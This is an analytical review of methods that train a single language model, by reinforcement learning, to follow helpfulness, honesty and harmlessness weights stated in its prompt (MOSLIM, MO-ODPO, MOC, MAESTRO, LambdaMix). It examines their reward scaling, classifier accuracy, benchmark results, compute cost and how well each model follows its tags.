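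It also depends on which responses are used to calculate the means and standard deviations. Zhang and colleagues record them "during the training phase", which seems to mean while the reward model trains, on answers written by other models. The policy's own answers could have a different mix of levels, and then their scores wouldn't have a mean of 0 or a variance of 1 either.

With only two levels, the two possible requests have exactly opposite rewards:

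(1 − p) − (1 − μ) = −(p − μ).

So whatever earns a reward under "harmlessness 2" gets an equal penalty under "harmlessness 1". Since the program picks levels at random, about half of the prompts with a harmlessness tag train the policy to be harmful.

### Learning a tag from rewards alone

Reinforcement learning can teach the policy what a tag means because the policy's responses vary from sample to sample. Suppose a prompt has the tag "helpfulness 2" and the policy writes a short, vague answer. That answer gets a higher reward than a thorough one, so training makes vague answers a little more likely after that tag. Over thousands of prompts, the policy learns to associate the number with a level of helpfulness.

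The weakness is that training can only reinforce the kinds of answers the policy sometimes writes. A fine-tuned model seldom gives a useless answer, so it has few chances to learn what "helpfulness 1" means. Supervised fine-tuning on tagged data solves this problem because the data includes bad answers with low ratings.

Zhang and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model and trained it on 34,000 prompts from HH-RLHF. They used each prompt once, in batches of 64, so the model had only about 530 batches to learn what every tag meant through PPO. They also tried two alternatives to PPO.

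REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples several responses to the same tagged prompt and compares each with the others:

advantage of response i = Rᵢ − average reward of the other responses.

If four responses get rewards of 1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, the best one has an advantage of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, where 0.2 is the average of the other three. RLOO doesn't need the value model, an extra network that PPO uses to predict reward.

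Online DPO samples two responses from the current policy, treats the one with the higher reward as preferred, and applies the DPO loss. Only the order of the two rewards matters, so dividing by three, the total number of objectives, has no effect. When the tag contains one request, standardising has no effect either, and the response with the higher probability of the requested level is preferred. When a tag contains several requests, the standard deviations still determine how much each request counts relative to the others.

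The experiments don't test the claim that developers can use ready-made models. Zhang and colleagues started with a policy they had fine-tuned themselves on other data from HH-RLHF. That fine-tuning involved no tags, so the method does work without preference-specific training in the sense they intend. But a published chat model already trained with heavy reinforcement learning might vary its answers much less, which would make it harder to teach new tags this way.

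### How accurate are the classifiers?

The more levels there are, the less often the classifiers pick the right one.

| Levels for helpfulness and honesty | 7 billion parameters | 57 billion | 72 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 91.7% | 93.9% | 96.5% |
| 2 | 66.0% | 70.7% | 72.2% |
| 3 | 47.3% | 51.5% | 54.9% |
| 5 | 29.1% | 36.4% | 38.2% |

With five levels, the smallest classifier is right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Always choosing the most common level would probably do better than random guessing. A classifier ten times larger is only nine percentage points more accurate.

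This is less damaging than it seems because the reward uses the probabilities, not just the top choice. A classifier that confuses levels 4 and 5 but reliably separates both from level 1 can still push the policy in roughly the right direction. The average distance between predicted and actual levels would show whether MOSLIM's classifiers can separate distant levels this way, but Zhang and colleagues report only the share of exact matches.

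The MOSLIM paper also reports a second accuracy, between 86% and 97%, for what it calls preference categories. This seems to measure whether the classifier can tell which objective an example belongs to. That is an odd skill for a reward model, since every response is more or less helpful, honest and harmless at the same time. It may also be an easy one, because the harmlessness labels come from a dataset of harmful requests with jailbreaks and the other labels from a dataset of mostly ordinary requests. A classifier could score well by recognising which dataset an example came from.

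The row with one level is harder to explain. If a head has only one level, its softmax always gives that level a probability of 1, so the standard deviation is zero and the standardised score is zero divided by zero. The helpfulness and honesty heads therefore couldn't have rewarded anything, yet the policies trained with these reward models got some of MOSLIM's best scores. Either the reward model compared levels across heads, as the end-to-end notation suggests, or the paper's list of levels is wrong.

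Zhang and colleagues also compared their classifiers with GPT-4, using two levels per objective. The 72-billion-parameter classifier was up to 20 points more accurate than GPT-4, and the smallest up to 15. However, the labels treated as correct were GPT-4's earlier ratings, which for helpfulness and honesty followed Cui and colleagues' scoring rules. The classifiers had trained on thousands of examples of those ratings, while GPT-4 was given different instructions for the comparison, adapted from standard benchmarks. The result mainly shows that the classifiers learned to imitate one way of rating, not that they judge answers better than GPT-4.

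### Scores against other methods

Zhang and colleagues compared policies on the same three benchmarks as Guo and colleagues: MT-Bench for helpfulness, HaluEval 2.0 (a test for factual errors) for honesty, and HackAPrompt (a collection of attempts to hack language models through their prompts) for harmlessness. Scores appear to be out of 5 on the first two and out of 1 on the third. The table shows the coarsest and finest reward models, all with 7 billion parameters. MOSLIM's policy was trained with PPO.

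| Method | Helpfulness, coarsest | Helpfulness, finest | Honesty, coarsest | Honesty, finest | Harmlessness, coarsest | Harmlessness, finest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MORLHF | 2.28 | 2.00 | 2.62 | 2.45 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Rewarded Soups | 2.85 | 2.60 | 3.01 | 2.83 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| RiC | 3.16 | 2.99 | 3.05 | 2.88 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| MOSLIM | 3.54 | 3.14 | 3.16 | 3.01 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

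MOSLIM scored highest on every measure, including with two and three levels. Its lead over MORLHF is large, at 57% on helpfulness with five levels, but MORLHF did suspiciously badly. MORLHF trains directly on the chosen mixture of rewards, while Rewarded Soups only approximates this by averaging parameters, so MORLHF should do about as well as Rewarded Soups or better. Yang and colleagues report that it consistently beat Rewarded Soups on conversations, and Rame and colleagues found the two nearly level on summaries. Zhang and colleagues also give no scores for the starting policy, so readers can't tell whether their MORLHF runs improved it.

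RiC is the more informative rival, since it also steers one policy through the prompt. MOSLIM beat it by 0.15 to 0.38 on helpfulness, by 0.11 to 0.13 on honesty and by 0.01 on harmlessness. There are no repeated runs or error bars, but the paper contains something close to a repeat by accident. Later tables, which compare sizes of reward model and training algorithms, include what should be the same MOSLIM policies. Seven of the twelve scores differ:

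| Levels | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.54 in both | 3.16 in both | 0.79 in both |
| 2 | 3.36 in both | 3.12, later 3.25 | 0.78, later 0.81 |
| 3 | 3.28, later 3.36 | 3.08, later 3.13 | 0.77, later 0.78 |
| 5 | 3.14 in both | 3.01, later 3.11 | 0.76, later 0.81 |

The differences reach 0.13 on honesty and 0.05 on harmlessness, at least as large as MOSLIM's leads over RiC on those measures. If scores for one configuration can vary this much, only the lead on helpfulness is meaningful. The differences could also come from an error in one of the tables. Zhang and colleagues have released only one version of the paper, in May 2025, with no link to code. Nobody appears to have published a replication, so outsiders can't check which explanation is right.

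Zhang and colleagues also don't report, for any of these comparisons, which tags the policies had in their prompts or which weights the baselines used. The tag can matter a lot, since "Harmlessness:5" sharply cut the helpfulness score of Guo and colleagues' policy. If MOSLIM's policy got the ideal tag for each benchmark while MORLHF used one fixed compromise for all of them, part of the difference in their scores comes from the test.

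MOSLIM also leaves Guo and colleagues' method out of the comparison, although it borrows their safety data and benchmarks and uses almost the same tags. That comparison would have been the best test of whether a developer can skip the supervised stage without losing anything.

The other experiments changed one part of MOSLIM at a time. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter reward model with the 72-billion one raised helpfulness by 0.04 to 0.15. The value model grew too, so some of that gain may come from better predictions of the reward rather than better judgements. Changing the training algorithm had a larger effect. Online DPO scored highest on 11 of the 12 measures, and with one level it scored 3.82 on helpfulness, compared with 3.54 for PPO. This is consistent with online DPO being unaffected by the scale of the reward, though the algorithms also differed in batch size and other settings.

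More levels mostly meant lower scores. With PPO and the smallest reward model, helpfulness fell from 3.54 with one level to 3.14 with five. There seems to be a trade-off between fine control and performance, and the highest scores come from the one-level version, which nominally offers no choice of helpfulness level.

### Does it save computing time?

Zhang and colleagues report 164 GPU hours for MOSLIM, 196 for MORLHF, 300 for RiC and 400 for Rewarded Soups. MOSLIM's figure is close to that of one ordinary PPO run, roughly as one would expect, because it trains one policy once. Adding tags to the prompts makes little difference to the compute that run needs. Like any single prompted policy, MOSLIM saves the most compute over MORLHF when users want many different trade-offs. MORLHF also needs three separate reward models, while MOSLIM uses one with three heads.

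The comparison with RiC is less convincing. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, RiC took about half as many GPU hours as a single MORLHF run. The reversal probably comes from the training settings. Yang and colleagues trained RiC's first stage for 20,000 steps of 8 examples, which took 54 GPU hours. Zhang and colleagues list 20,000 steps of 64 examples, or 1.28 million examples in total, compared with 34,000 prompts for MOSLIM. If GPU time rises in proportion to the number of examples, RiC with the original batch size would have taken about 38 hours on Zhang and colleagues' hardware, well under MOSLIM's 164. The extra rounds in which RiC generates its own data would add to that, but probably not enough to reach MOSLIM's total.

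So the case for MOSLIM over RiC has to rest on the supervised data it doesn't need and on how well it steers.

### Does the policy do what the tag asks?

Zhang and colleagues tested steering on the policy trained with Online DPO and five levels, giving it a tag with one objective and varying the level. The average score rose from 2.5 to 3.8 for helpfulness and from 2.51 to 3.79 for honesty, but only from 0.72 to 0.77 for harmlessness.

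The first two results show that reinforcement learning alone can teach a policy to respond to target levels, which is MOSLIM's main achievement. But the policy follows the tags loosely. Changing the request from "helpfulness 1" to "helpfulness 5" changes the score by 1.3 points. The table compares MOSLIM's range with that of Controllable Preference Optimization, which uses preference-specific fine-tuning. For this comparison, MOSLIM's helpfulness and honesty scores are assumed to run from 1 to 5.

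| Objective | MOSLIM's scores, lowest to highest tag | Share of the scale | Controllable Preference Optimization's scores | Share of the scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness | 2.5 to 3.8 | 33% | 1.29 to 6.92 | 63% |
| Honesty | 2.51 to 3.79 | 32% | 5.36 to 8.80 | 38% |
| Harmlessness | 0.72 to 0.77 | 5% | 1.56 to 7.64 | 68% |

The base models and scoring methods differ, so the exact percentages don't mean much, but the pattern fits the earlier worry about learning from rewards alone. With "helpfulness 1" in the prompt, Guo and colleagues' policy gave nearly worthless answers, having trained on examples of them. MOSLIM's policy still scored 2.5, perhaps because it seldom wrote anything bad enough to learn from. This matters little to most users, since few people want a useless answer, but it matters more to someone who needs bad answers, for example to train a classifier.

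Harmlessness is a bigger failure. A mismatch in the data is a likelier cause than the benchmark or a weak reward. The harmlessness head was trained on 3,000 harmful requests with jailbreaks, while the policy was trained on ordinary HH-RLHF conversations. If the head rated nearly all of the policy's answers in those conversations as harmless, the tag would rarely have changed which answer got the higher reward. The benchmark can't be the whole reason, because Guo and colleagues measured a wide range on prompts from the same collection. The reward should also have been strong enough, since it reverses completely when the tag changes.

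The harmlessness scores are also hard to reconcile. With a tag for maximum harmlessness and helpfulness, the same policy scored 0.87 on harmlessness and 3.77 on helpfulness. Adding the request for helpfulness therefore seems to have raised harmlessness by 0.10, twice the effect of the harmlessness tag. In the comparison of training algorithms, this policy scored 0.86 on harmlessness and 3.32 on helpfulness. Those two scores don't fit either likely choice of tags, because maximum levels should put helpfulness near 3.8 and a mixture of levels should put harmlessness below 0.77.

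In the test with two objectives, adding harmlessness to the tag barely reduced helpfulness, which is encouraging. But Zhang and colleagues tested pairs only at their maximum levels. They didn't try a tag such as "helpfulness 5" with "honesty 2", or measure what happens when no answer can satisfy both requests. In that case the tag doesn't specify which objective takes priority, so the result depends on the standard deviations in the mapping. Lee and colleagues set the priority explicitly by putting weights in the tag, followed by a description of each objective.

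## How can reinforcement learning teach one model to follow any stated weights?

Reinforcement learning alone can teach a policy what the weights in a tag mean. The methods for doing this share one training loop and differ mainly in which weights they train the policy on and how they turn the scores into an update.

### The shared training loop

Each step of training goes as follows.

1. A program draws a preference vector at random, such as 0.8 for harmlessness and 0.2 for helpfulness, and writes it into a prompt.
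2. The policy reads the tagged prompt and writes a response.
3. A reward model for each objective scores the response.
4. The program combines the scores using the weights from the tag, and training makes the response more or less likely according to the total.

As in MOSLIM, the reward models don't get the tag, so it steers only the policy. Over many steps, training maximises

average over w drawn from p of [w₁J₁(w) + … + wₙJₙ(w)],

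minus the usual KL penalty. Here Jᵢ(w) is the policy's average score on objective i when its prompt states the weights w, and p is the distribution from which the program draws the weights. MORLHF maximises the same sum for a single fixed w.

### Why the policy can follow weights it never saw

Training covers only some of the infinitely many preference vectors. In *Conditioned Language Policy*, Wang, Kidambi and colleagues (2024) point out that the number of policies needed to cover every trade-off could in theory grow exponentially with the number of objectives. They hoped that one language model would be expressive enough to approximate all of them.

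The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, π*_w(y) ∝ π₀(y) e^(weighted score/β), gives a more specific reason for optimism. If w lies between two other vectors u and v, so that w = (1 − t)u + tv, it follows that

π*_w(y) ∝ π*_u(y)^(1−t) × π*_v(y)^t.

The best policy for in-between weights is therefore a blend of the best policies on either side. In the earlier example with three hunting answers and β at 0.1, the plain list had a probability of 11% when helpfulness had weight 0.4 and 79% when it had weight 0.6. Multiplying the two policies' probabilities for each answer, taking the square root, and rescaling so the results sum to 1 gives the plain list 42%, which is exactly its probability under even weights. A policy that has learned to follow "40%" and "60%" therefore only has to treat 50 as halfway between 40 and 60 to follow "50%".

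He and colleagues tested this with their method, Multi-Objective Control (MOC). They trained a policy on 11 preference vectors in steps of 0.1, then tested it on four random groups of other vectors, such as 0.91 and 0.09. In every group, the balance between the two rewards shifted in the same order as the weights. RiC got at least one pair out of order in five of eight tests. The groups were probably small, since the reported rank correlations are the values that five vectors would give. Training included both ends of the range, so every new vector lay between two that the policy had trained on.

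A developer could skip the in-between training by training one policy per objective and blending their predictions with the formula. Wang, Kidambi and colleagues prove that this is nearly optimal when the single-objective policies are well enough aligned, and give a case where it fails. In the hunting example, blending may fail because a policy trained only for helpfulness almost never writes the cautious list with legal advice, and neither does one trained only for harmlessness. The blend depends on the exact values of those tiny probabilities, which training rarely tests. A policy trained on even weights sometimes writes the cautious list and gets a reward for it.

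### Early results with small models

Wang, Kidambi and colleagues tested the loop at Google on T5, a family of small language models. Most of their policies had 220 million parameters and summarised news articles. Of the three rewards, the one for factual consistency favoured short summaries, while those for overlap with a reference summary and for general quality favoured longer ones.

Their own method applies the weights to the model's parameters instead of stating them in the prompt. It keeps a copy of some or all of the parameters for each reward and averages the copies in the requested proportions, as Rewarded Soups does, but it trains the copies together under random weights. A baseline policy used the same training loop but received the weights in its prompt.

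Both approaches largely beat Rewarded Soups, so training on in-between weights helped. But the prompted policy's scores clustered on a small part of the front. It also took about 60,000 training steps to become steerable, compared with 10,000 for the version that copied all the parameters. Copying only the attention layers worked nearly as well as copying everything and used about a fifth of the extra memory.

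The prompted policy was also particularly sensitive to which weights it was trained on. Lee and colleagues report that, in the *Conditioned Language Policy* experiments, it was more steerable when the weights came from a narrower distribution. This is a problem for a method meant to cover every preference, and much of the later work tries to address it.

### Learning from pairs of responses

*Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) keeps the training loop but replaces the numerical reward with a choice between two responses. In this method, MO-ODPO, the prompt starts with a line such as "Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2". The policy writes two responses, and the one with the higher weighted score becomes the preferred response in the ordinary DPO loss.

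Suppose response A scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, and response B scores 0.4 and 0.8. With 80% of the weight on helpfulness, A has the higher weighted score, 0.78 to 0.48. With 80% on harmlessness, B has the higher score, 0.72 to 0.42. Training therefore favors a different response under each weighting, so the policy learns to adjust its responses to the weights stated in the prompt.

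If one response is better on both objectives, it is preferred whatever weights the prompt states, so the policy can't learn from that pair how to follow the weights. MO-ODPO therefore depends on the policy already producing pairs in which each response is better on a different objective. It also needs scores on comparable scales, so Gupta and colleagues rescaled theirs to roughly 0 to 1.

They drew the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random lists of non-negative numbers that sum to one. Its density is proportional to

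w₁^(α₁−1) × w₂^(α₂−1) × … × wₙ^(αₙ−1),

where the αs determine which weights are common. For two objectives with equal αs:

| α₁ and α₂ | Where the weights concentrate | Draws that give each objective between 30% and 70% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | Near the ends | 26% |
| 1 | Nowhere, all weights are equally likely | 40% |
| 5 | Near the middle | 80% |

The best α depended on the task. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, a low α produced a policy that could be helpful or harmless but nothing in between. When the task was summarizing Reddit posts, the policy's scores barely changed with the weights if α was high. Gupta and colleagues tried several values and settled on 1.0 for the first task and 0.7 for the second. A developer with new objectives would have to repeat this search.

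With these settings, MO-ODPO produced a better front on two sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model than Rewarded Soups, RiC and a policy that was given the same tag but trained on the numerical reward. The exception was a version of Rewarded Soups built from two policies trained separately with online DPO, which scored higher on each single objective and covered a wider range, but gave worse compromises in the middle.

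Gupta and colleagues also had Gemini 1.0 Ultra compare responses to 1,000 prompts, with 80% of the weight on one objective or the other. A method won a comparison if its response was better on one objective and at least as good on the other. MO-ODPO's win rate was 3 to 15% higher than its rivals'. Its lead was smallest over the policy trained with the same tag but with a numerical reward instead of preference pairs, which suggests that the training loop the two methods share matters more than the switch to pairs.

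An example from Gupta and colleagues shows how hard it is to judge steering by reading the responses. The user asks how to use a fake identity to get a job as a bank teller, and the tag puts 80% of the weight on helpfulness. MO-ODPO's policy gave a warning against this and a list of the risks, while the policy with the numerical reward gave suggestions for a fake résumé and made-up skills. Gupta and colleagues present the first answer as a good balance. It is the better answer, but the second follows the stated weights more literally.

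Lee and colleagues couldn't reproduce MO-ODPO's wide fronts on LLaMA-2-7B. After four epochs (passes through the data), scores had improved slightly but still hardly changed with the stated weights. They trained only a small set of added parameters, while Gupta and colleagues updated all of a larger model. Lee and colleagues conclude that the result depends mostly on how steerable the starting model is. This is plausible because the method learns from pairs of responses, and few pairs contain a trade-off if a model's responses to a prompt are all much alike.

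### Tying the scores to the weights

He and colleagues think a weighted sum gives too little control. They illustrate this with a game in which a fisherman spends each turn fishing or gathering wood, and collects about 100 items. With 60% of the weight on wood, collecting only wood gives a weighted sum of 60, while collecting 60 pieces of wood and 40 fish gives 52. Policies trained on the weighted sum therefore tended to do mostly one job. MOC's policy collected the items roughly in proportion to the weights.

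He et al. treat this as a failure of the weighted sum, but "60%" means different things in the two methods. In a weighted sum it is an exchange rate between wood and fish, while in MOC it is the share of wood the user wants, which is closer to a target level.

MOC gets this behaviour by adding a penalty to the ordinary objective. Training maximises

c₁ × (weighted sum) − c₂ × max(0, D − φ),

where D is the mean squared difference between the average rewards and the weights, and φ, set to 0.1, is the difference that MOC tolerates.

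The coefficients c₁ and c₂ sum to one, and MOC recalculates them during training. Each term has a gradient, which is the direction of change in the parameters that improves it fastest. MOC chooses the coefficients that make the vector c₁g₁ + c₂g₂ as short as possible, where g₁ and g₂ are the two gradients. For example, if g₁ is (2, 0) and g₂ is (0, 1), the shortest combination has c₁ = 0.2 and c₂ = 0.8, which gives (0.4, 0.8). A small step in that direction improves both terms at the same rate, even though the first gradient is twice as long. If the shortest combination has length zero, no small step improves both.

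Calculating two full gradients for a 7-billion-parameter model at every step would be slow. MOC instead estimates the coefficients from PPO's advantages, which training needs anyway, so a run takes about as much compute as ordinary RLHF and fits on one 48-gigabyte GPU. The justification for this estimate is an upper bound, but the last step of its proof drops a factor of 1/π_old. Since π_old is a probability, that factor is at least 1, and dropping it can make the bound too small. The shortcut may still work in practice, but the guarantee that both terms improve doesn't apply to it.

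A bigger problem is whether rewards and weights are on the same scale. In the fishing game, both can be read as shares of the items. For language models, He and colleagues rescale each reward to

(r − mean) / (2 × standard deviation) + 1,

using running averages from training. They say this makes the range of the rewards similar to that of the weights. The penalty then asks for the following scores:

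| Weight on an objective | Score at which the penalty is zero |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | The mean |
| 0.5 | One standard deviation below the mean |
| 0 | Two standard deviations below the mean |

No weight corresponds to an above-average score. With even weights, the penalty pushes an average policy to do worse on both objectives, while the weighted sum pushes it to do better. The weight and reward scales overlap, but a weight of 0.5 doesn't correspond to a reward anyone would want.

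The penalty may help anyway, because it pushes hardest against the objective the user weights least. If the weights are 0.8 for harmlessness and 0.2 for helpfulness, an average policy is 0.2 above its harmlessness target and 0.8 above its helpfulness target, so the penalty pushes helpfulness down four times as hard. This makes responses differ more as the weights change, though partly by making them worse on the lower-weighted objective.

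He and colleagues removed the terms one at a time, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The table gives each method's hypervolume (the area of outcomes that its results dominate, where larger is better) and how many of the 55 pairs of preference vectors came out in the wrong order.

| Training | Hypervolume | Pairs in the wrong order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted sum only | 6.33 | 12 |
| Penalty only | 1.87 | 27 |
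| Both | 10.91 | 1 |

The penalty alone gave poor scores in essentially random order, as one might expect from the targets. Adding it to the weighted sum improved both measures a lot. This is the best evidence for MOC, although the weighted-sum policy did surprisingly badly, given that the method worked well in other studies.

The main comparison used LLaMA-2-7B and measured hypervolume on two pairs of objectives.

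| Method | Humour and helpfulness | Harmlessness and helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MOC | 14.176 | 10.220 |
| RiC | 6.692 | 9.257 |
| MORLHF | 6.769 | 9.047 |
| Rewarded Soups | 6.100 | 8.905 |

MOC covered more than twice the area of any rival on humour and helpfulness, but only 10% more than RiC on harmlessness and helpfulness. The first margin looks too large, since MORLHF should be hard to beat by that much. Part of the gap comes from testing MOC on 11 preference vectors and MORLHF on five. If the front were a straight line and the area were measured from its corner, the six extra points would add about a fifth to the area.

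MOC's leads over RiC also changed a lot in the test with unseen weights. They shrank to between 2% and 21% on humour and helpfulness, and grew to between 35% and 60% on harmlessness and helpfulness. He and colleagues warn against comparing the hypervolumes from the two tests, because random weights don't reach the ends of the front. Still, MOC's advantage depends so much on the choice of weights that it is hard to say how large it is.

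MOC and MORLHF tied on control, with a perfect rank correlation between weights and rewards on both pairs of objectives. Rewarded Soups was close behind, at 1.00 and 0.96, and only RiC was clearly worse, at 0.78 and 0.91. Matching MORLHF's control with one model instead of several is a real achievement, but it falls short of the win over every baseline that He and colleagues describe.

Adding a third objective made control harder. With harmlessness, helpfulness and humour, MOC's average rank correlation fell to 0.66, still twice RiC's 0.33. High rewards also don't guarantee good answers. When asked how to get close to a crocodile, the policy recommended a really big hat when all the weight was on humour, and enchantments and leather armour when the weight was split evenly between humour and helpfulness.

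### Practising on the weights that go worst

MOC practises on a fixed grid of weights and MO-ODPO on a fixed distribution. Lee and colleagues let the distribution change during training. Their method, MAESTRO, treats training as a game between the policy, which tries to raise the weighted reward, and an adversary, which chooses the distribution of weights and tries to lower it:

maximise over policies the minimum over α of the average weighted reward, with w drawn from Dirichlet(α).

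The policy's prompt contains the weight tag, then a system message, then the user's request. The system message has a sentence describing each objective and an instruction to favour those with higher weights. Without the descriptions, the policy covered less of the two extremes.

Training starts with every α at 1, so all weights are equally likely. Each round then has four steps.

1. The program takes eight prompts, draws a preference vector for each, and has the policy respond.
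2. It replaces each score with a number between 0 and 1 that says roughly how the response ranks among the eight on that objective, then takes the weighted sum, R. This keeps an objective with large scores from dominating the adversary's choice.
3. It updates the distribution so that weights with a below-average R become more common.
4. It draws weights for 64 more prompts from the new distribution and updates the policy with PPO. This step uses the original scores.

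The third step uses the formula

new αᵢ = αᵢ × e^(−ηgᵢ),

where gᵢ estimates how much R would rise if αᵢ increased, and η is the adversary's learning rate, normally 0.1. The estimate is the average over the eight responses of

(R − average R) × (log wᵢ − ψ(αᵢ) + ψ(α₁ + … + αₙ)).

The second bracket measures how much more likely these weights would become if αᵢ increased. The digamma function ψ makes the bracket average to zero.

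When both αs are 1, the second bracket equals log wᵢ + 1. Suppose the policy's response to a prompt with weights 0.9 for harmlessness and 0.1 for helpfulness has an R 0.2 below average. The bracket is 0.89 for harmlessness and −1.30 for helpfulness. If this response were typical of the batch, the harmlessness α would rise to about 1.02 and the helpfulness α would fall to about 0.97, so the next weights drawn would tend to favour harmlessness. If the policy did badly on even weights instead, both αs would rise and the weights drawn would tend to be more even.

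Eight responses to eight different prompts give a noisy estimate, but each step is small, so errors can average out over a run. A more fundamental problem is that the adversary chooses weights where the reward is low, even if the policy could do little better there. When objectives conflict, the best achievable weighted sum is lower when the weights are balanced than when one objective has all the weight. Among the three hunting answers, the highest possible total is 0.5 with equal weights and 1 with all the weight on one objective. Even a perfect policy would therefore score lowest near equal weights, and the adversary would keep choosing those weights for training. Measuring the shortfall from the best possible reward would fix this, but to find that reward, a developer would have to train a separate policy for each preference vector.

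Lee and colleagues report that the adversary concentrates on the interior of the weight range rather than the ends. They consider this a good sign because the interior is where the objectives require real compromises. But finding difficult weights is less useful if no amount of training can improve the model's performance on them.

### How well MAESTRO works

The main tests used LLaMA-2-7B on BeaverTails, a dataset of mostly harmful requests. The table gives average hypervolumes over five training runs. Bone Soups is a version of Rewarded Soups that trains its policies on uneven mixtures of the rewards before averaging the policies. Panacea also trains one policy under random weights, but puts those weights into the policy's parameters.

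| Method | Harmlessness and helpfulness | Humour and helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 8.87 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 6.98 |
| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 | 5.54 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 4.46 |
| RiC | 6.60 | 4.55 |

MAESTRO's lead over Bone Soups is much larger than the variation between runs, which was at most about 0.4 for either method. The largest gains came where the method is designed to produce them. On harmlessness and helpfulness, MAESTRO's weighted reward at the worst-served preference vector was 0.76, compared with 0.41 for Bone Soups. For summaries, where the two rewards barely conflict, MAESTRO and Bone Soups effectively tied at 1.48 and 1.47.

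MORLHF is missing from the five-run comparison, presumably because it would have taken 55 runs for each pair of objectives. Lee and colleagues compare it with MAESTRO only on plotted fronts, where MAESTRO's single policy matches or beats MORLHF. That result is impressive, but it rests on less evidence than the results in the table.

To find out whether the adversary matters, Lee and colleagues trained the same policy with three fixed distributions, this time on HH-RLHF.

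| Fixed αs | Harmlessness and helpfulness | Humour and helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 and 5 (middle) | Best of the three | Worst of the three, the front collapses |
| 0.5 and 0.5 (ends) | Worse than the middle | Recovers the front |

The third distribution, with αs of 1, didn't cover the difficult weights on humour and helpfulness either. MAESTRO matched or beat all three distributions on both pairs, by a modest margin on the first and a large one on the second. This confirms Gupta and colleagues' finding, from other models, that no single distribution suits every pair of objectives.

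It is less clear why the adversary solves the problem. If the adversary moves towards the middle whenever objectives conflict, it should end up with something like αs of 5, which was the worst choice for humour and helpfulness. Perhaps the gradual shift matters, since the policy can learn the extremes before it practises compromises. A run with the same shift on a fixed schedule and no adversary would test this.

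MAESTRO took 8.95 GPU hours to train, while MORLHF took 101.94. Almost all of this saving comes from training one policy instead of eleven, so the shared loop with a fixed distribution would save about as much. Comparing MAESTRO with other single-model methods is a better test of its efficiency. RiC took 20.12 hours and Panacea took 20.37.

The KL penalty holds back a shared policy more than one trained on a single objective. If a policy with two objectives ignored its tag, each objective would have an average weight of 0.5 and would pull on the policy half as hard as it would in a run of its own, while the penalty would be just as strong. Lee and colleagues suggest dividing the penalty coefficient β by the number of objectives to make up for this. The fronts improved when they did, but they also let the policy move further from the starting model in another way, so the smaller β may not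 explain all of the improvement.

### Do tags work on larger models?

Most of this evidence comes from models that were small or old by late 2026, with two or three objectives.

| Method | Main policy model | Most objectives at once | Weights in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompted baseline of Wang, Kidambi and colleagues | T5, 220 million parameters | 3 | Random |
| MO-ODPO | PaLM 2 XS | 2 | Fixed distribution, tuned for each task |
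| MOC | LLaMA-2-7B | 3 | Grid of 11 vectors for two objectives |
| MAESTRO | LLaMA-2-7B | 3 | Distribution that adapts during training |

He and colleagues also tested MOC with six objectives, but in a fruit-collecting game rather than on a language model. They got slightly higher hypervolumes from Llama-3-8B than from LLaMA-2-7B (10.44 against 10.22), but the two models are too close in size to show what happens with larger ones.

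The best test on newer models is Karouzos and Aletras (2026), *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*. They used four models, up to the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6, and retrained several earlier methods with GRPO to compare them directly. The tasks were answering sensitive questions helpfully but harmlessly, solving maths problems while following formatting rules, and rewriting comments to hide personal details without changing much of the wording.

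Their own method, LambdaMix, doesn't use a tag. It leaves the model's original parameters W₀ frozen and trains a small adapter, or set of added parameters, for each objective. With two objectives, each adapted layer becomes

W = W₀ + s(λ₁B₁A₁ + λ₂B₂A₂),

where BᵢAᵢ is the adapter for objective i, the λs are the user's weights and s is a constant. The same λs weight the rewards during training. This is close to what Wang, Kidambi and colleagues did with whole copies of the parameters, at a fraction of the memory.

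The table compares LambdaMix with a policy that reads the weights in its prompt. Both started from the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 and trained on 32,000 responses.

| Measure | LambdaMix | Weights in the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Range of helpfulness scores across all weights | 1.93 | 0.30 |
| Range of harmlessness scores across all weights | 1.98 | 0.38 |
| Helpfulness with even weights | 5.59 | 5.38 |
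| Harmlessness with even weights | 8.49 | 8.16 |
| Hypervolume | 0.874 | 0.776 |

With even weights, the prompted policy beat a policy trained specifically for that balance, which scored 5.04 and 7.75. But switching the tag from one extreme to the other changed its scores only about a sixth as much as changing LambdaMix's weights did. Wang, Kidambi and colleagues saw the same pattern in a model about forty times smaller, where training with tags improved the scores but left them close together.

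MOC's penalty didn't reliably solve this. On the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, MOC had the widest range of the earlier single-model methods, at 0.58 for helpfulness compared with LambdaMix's 0.79. On the 9-billion-parameter model, the plain tag had both a wider range and a higher hypervolume than MOC. Karouzos and Aletras had to adapt MOC to GRPO, so their results may understate how well it can work.

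An experiment with LambdaMix suggests why tags are slow to take effect. Karouzos and Aletras varied the weights in the reward but mixed the adapters evenly throughout training, and the range of helpfulness scores fell from 1.93 to 0.14. Training can only reinforce differences between responses if the policy produces different responses under different weights, so varying the reward isn't enough. Adapters create these differences as soon as they learn anything. With a tag, the model has to learn that a few digits at the start of the prompt should change its answer.

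Longer training might help, since both T5 and PaLM 2 became more steerable well after their scores had started to improve. But the amount of training can't be the only factor, because Lee and colleagues got a wide range from LLaMA-2-7B with one pass through about 30,000 prompts, similar to the 32,000 responses here. The difference could come from any of three things: their adversary, their descriptions of the objectives or their less heavily trained starting model. Karouzos and Aletras didn't include MAESTRO in their comparison, so its approach to choosing weights remains untested on current models.

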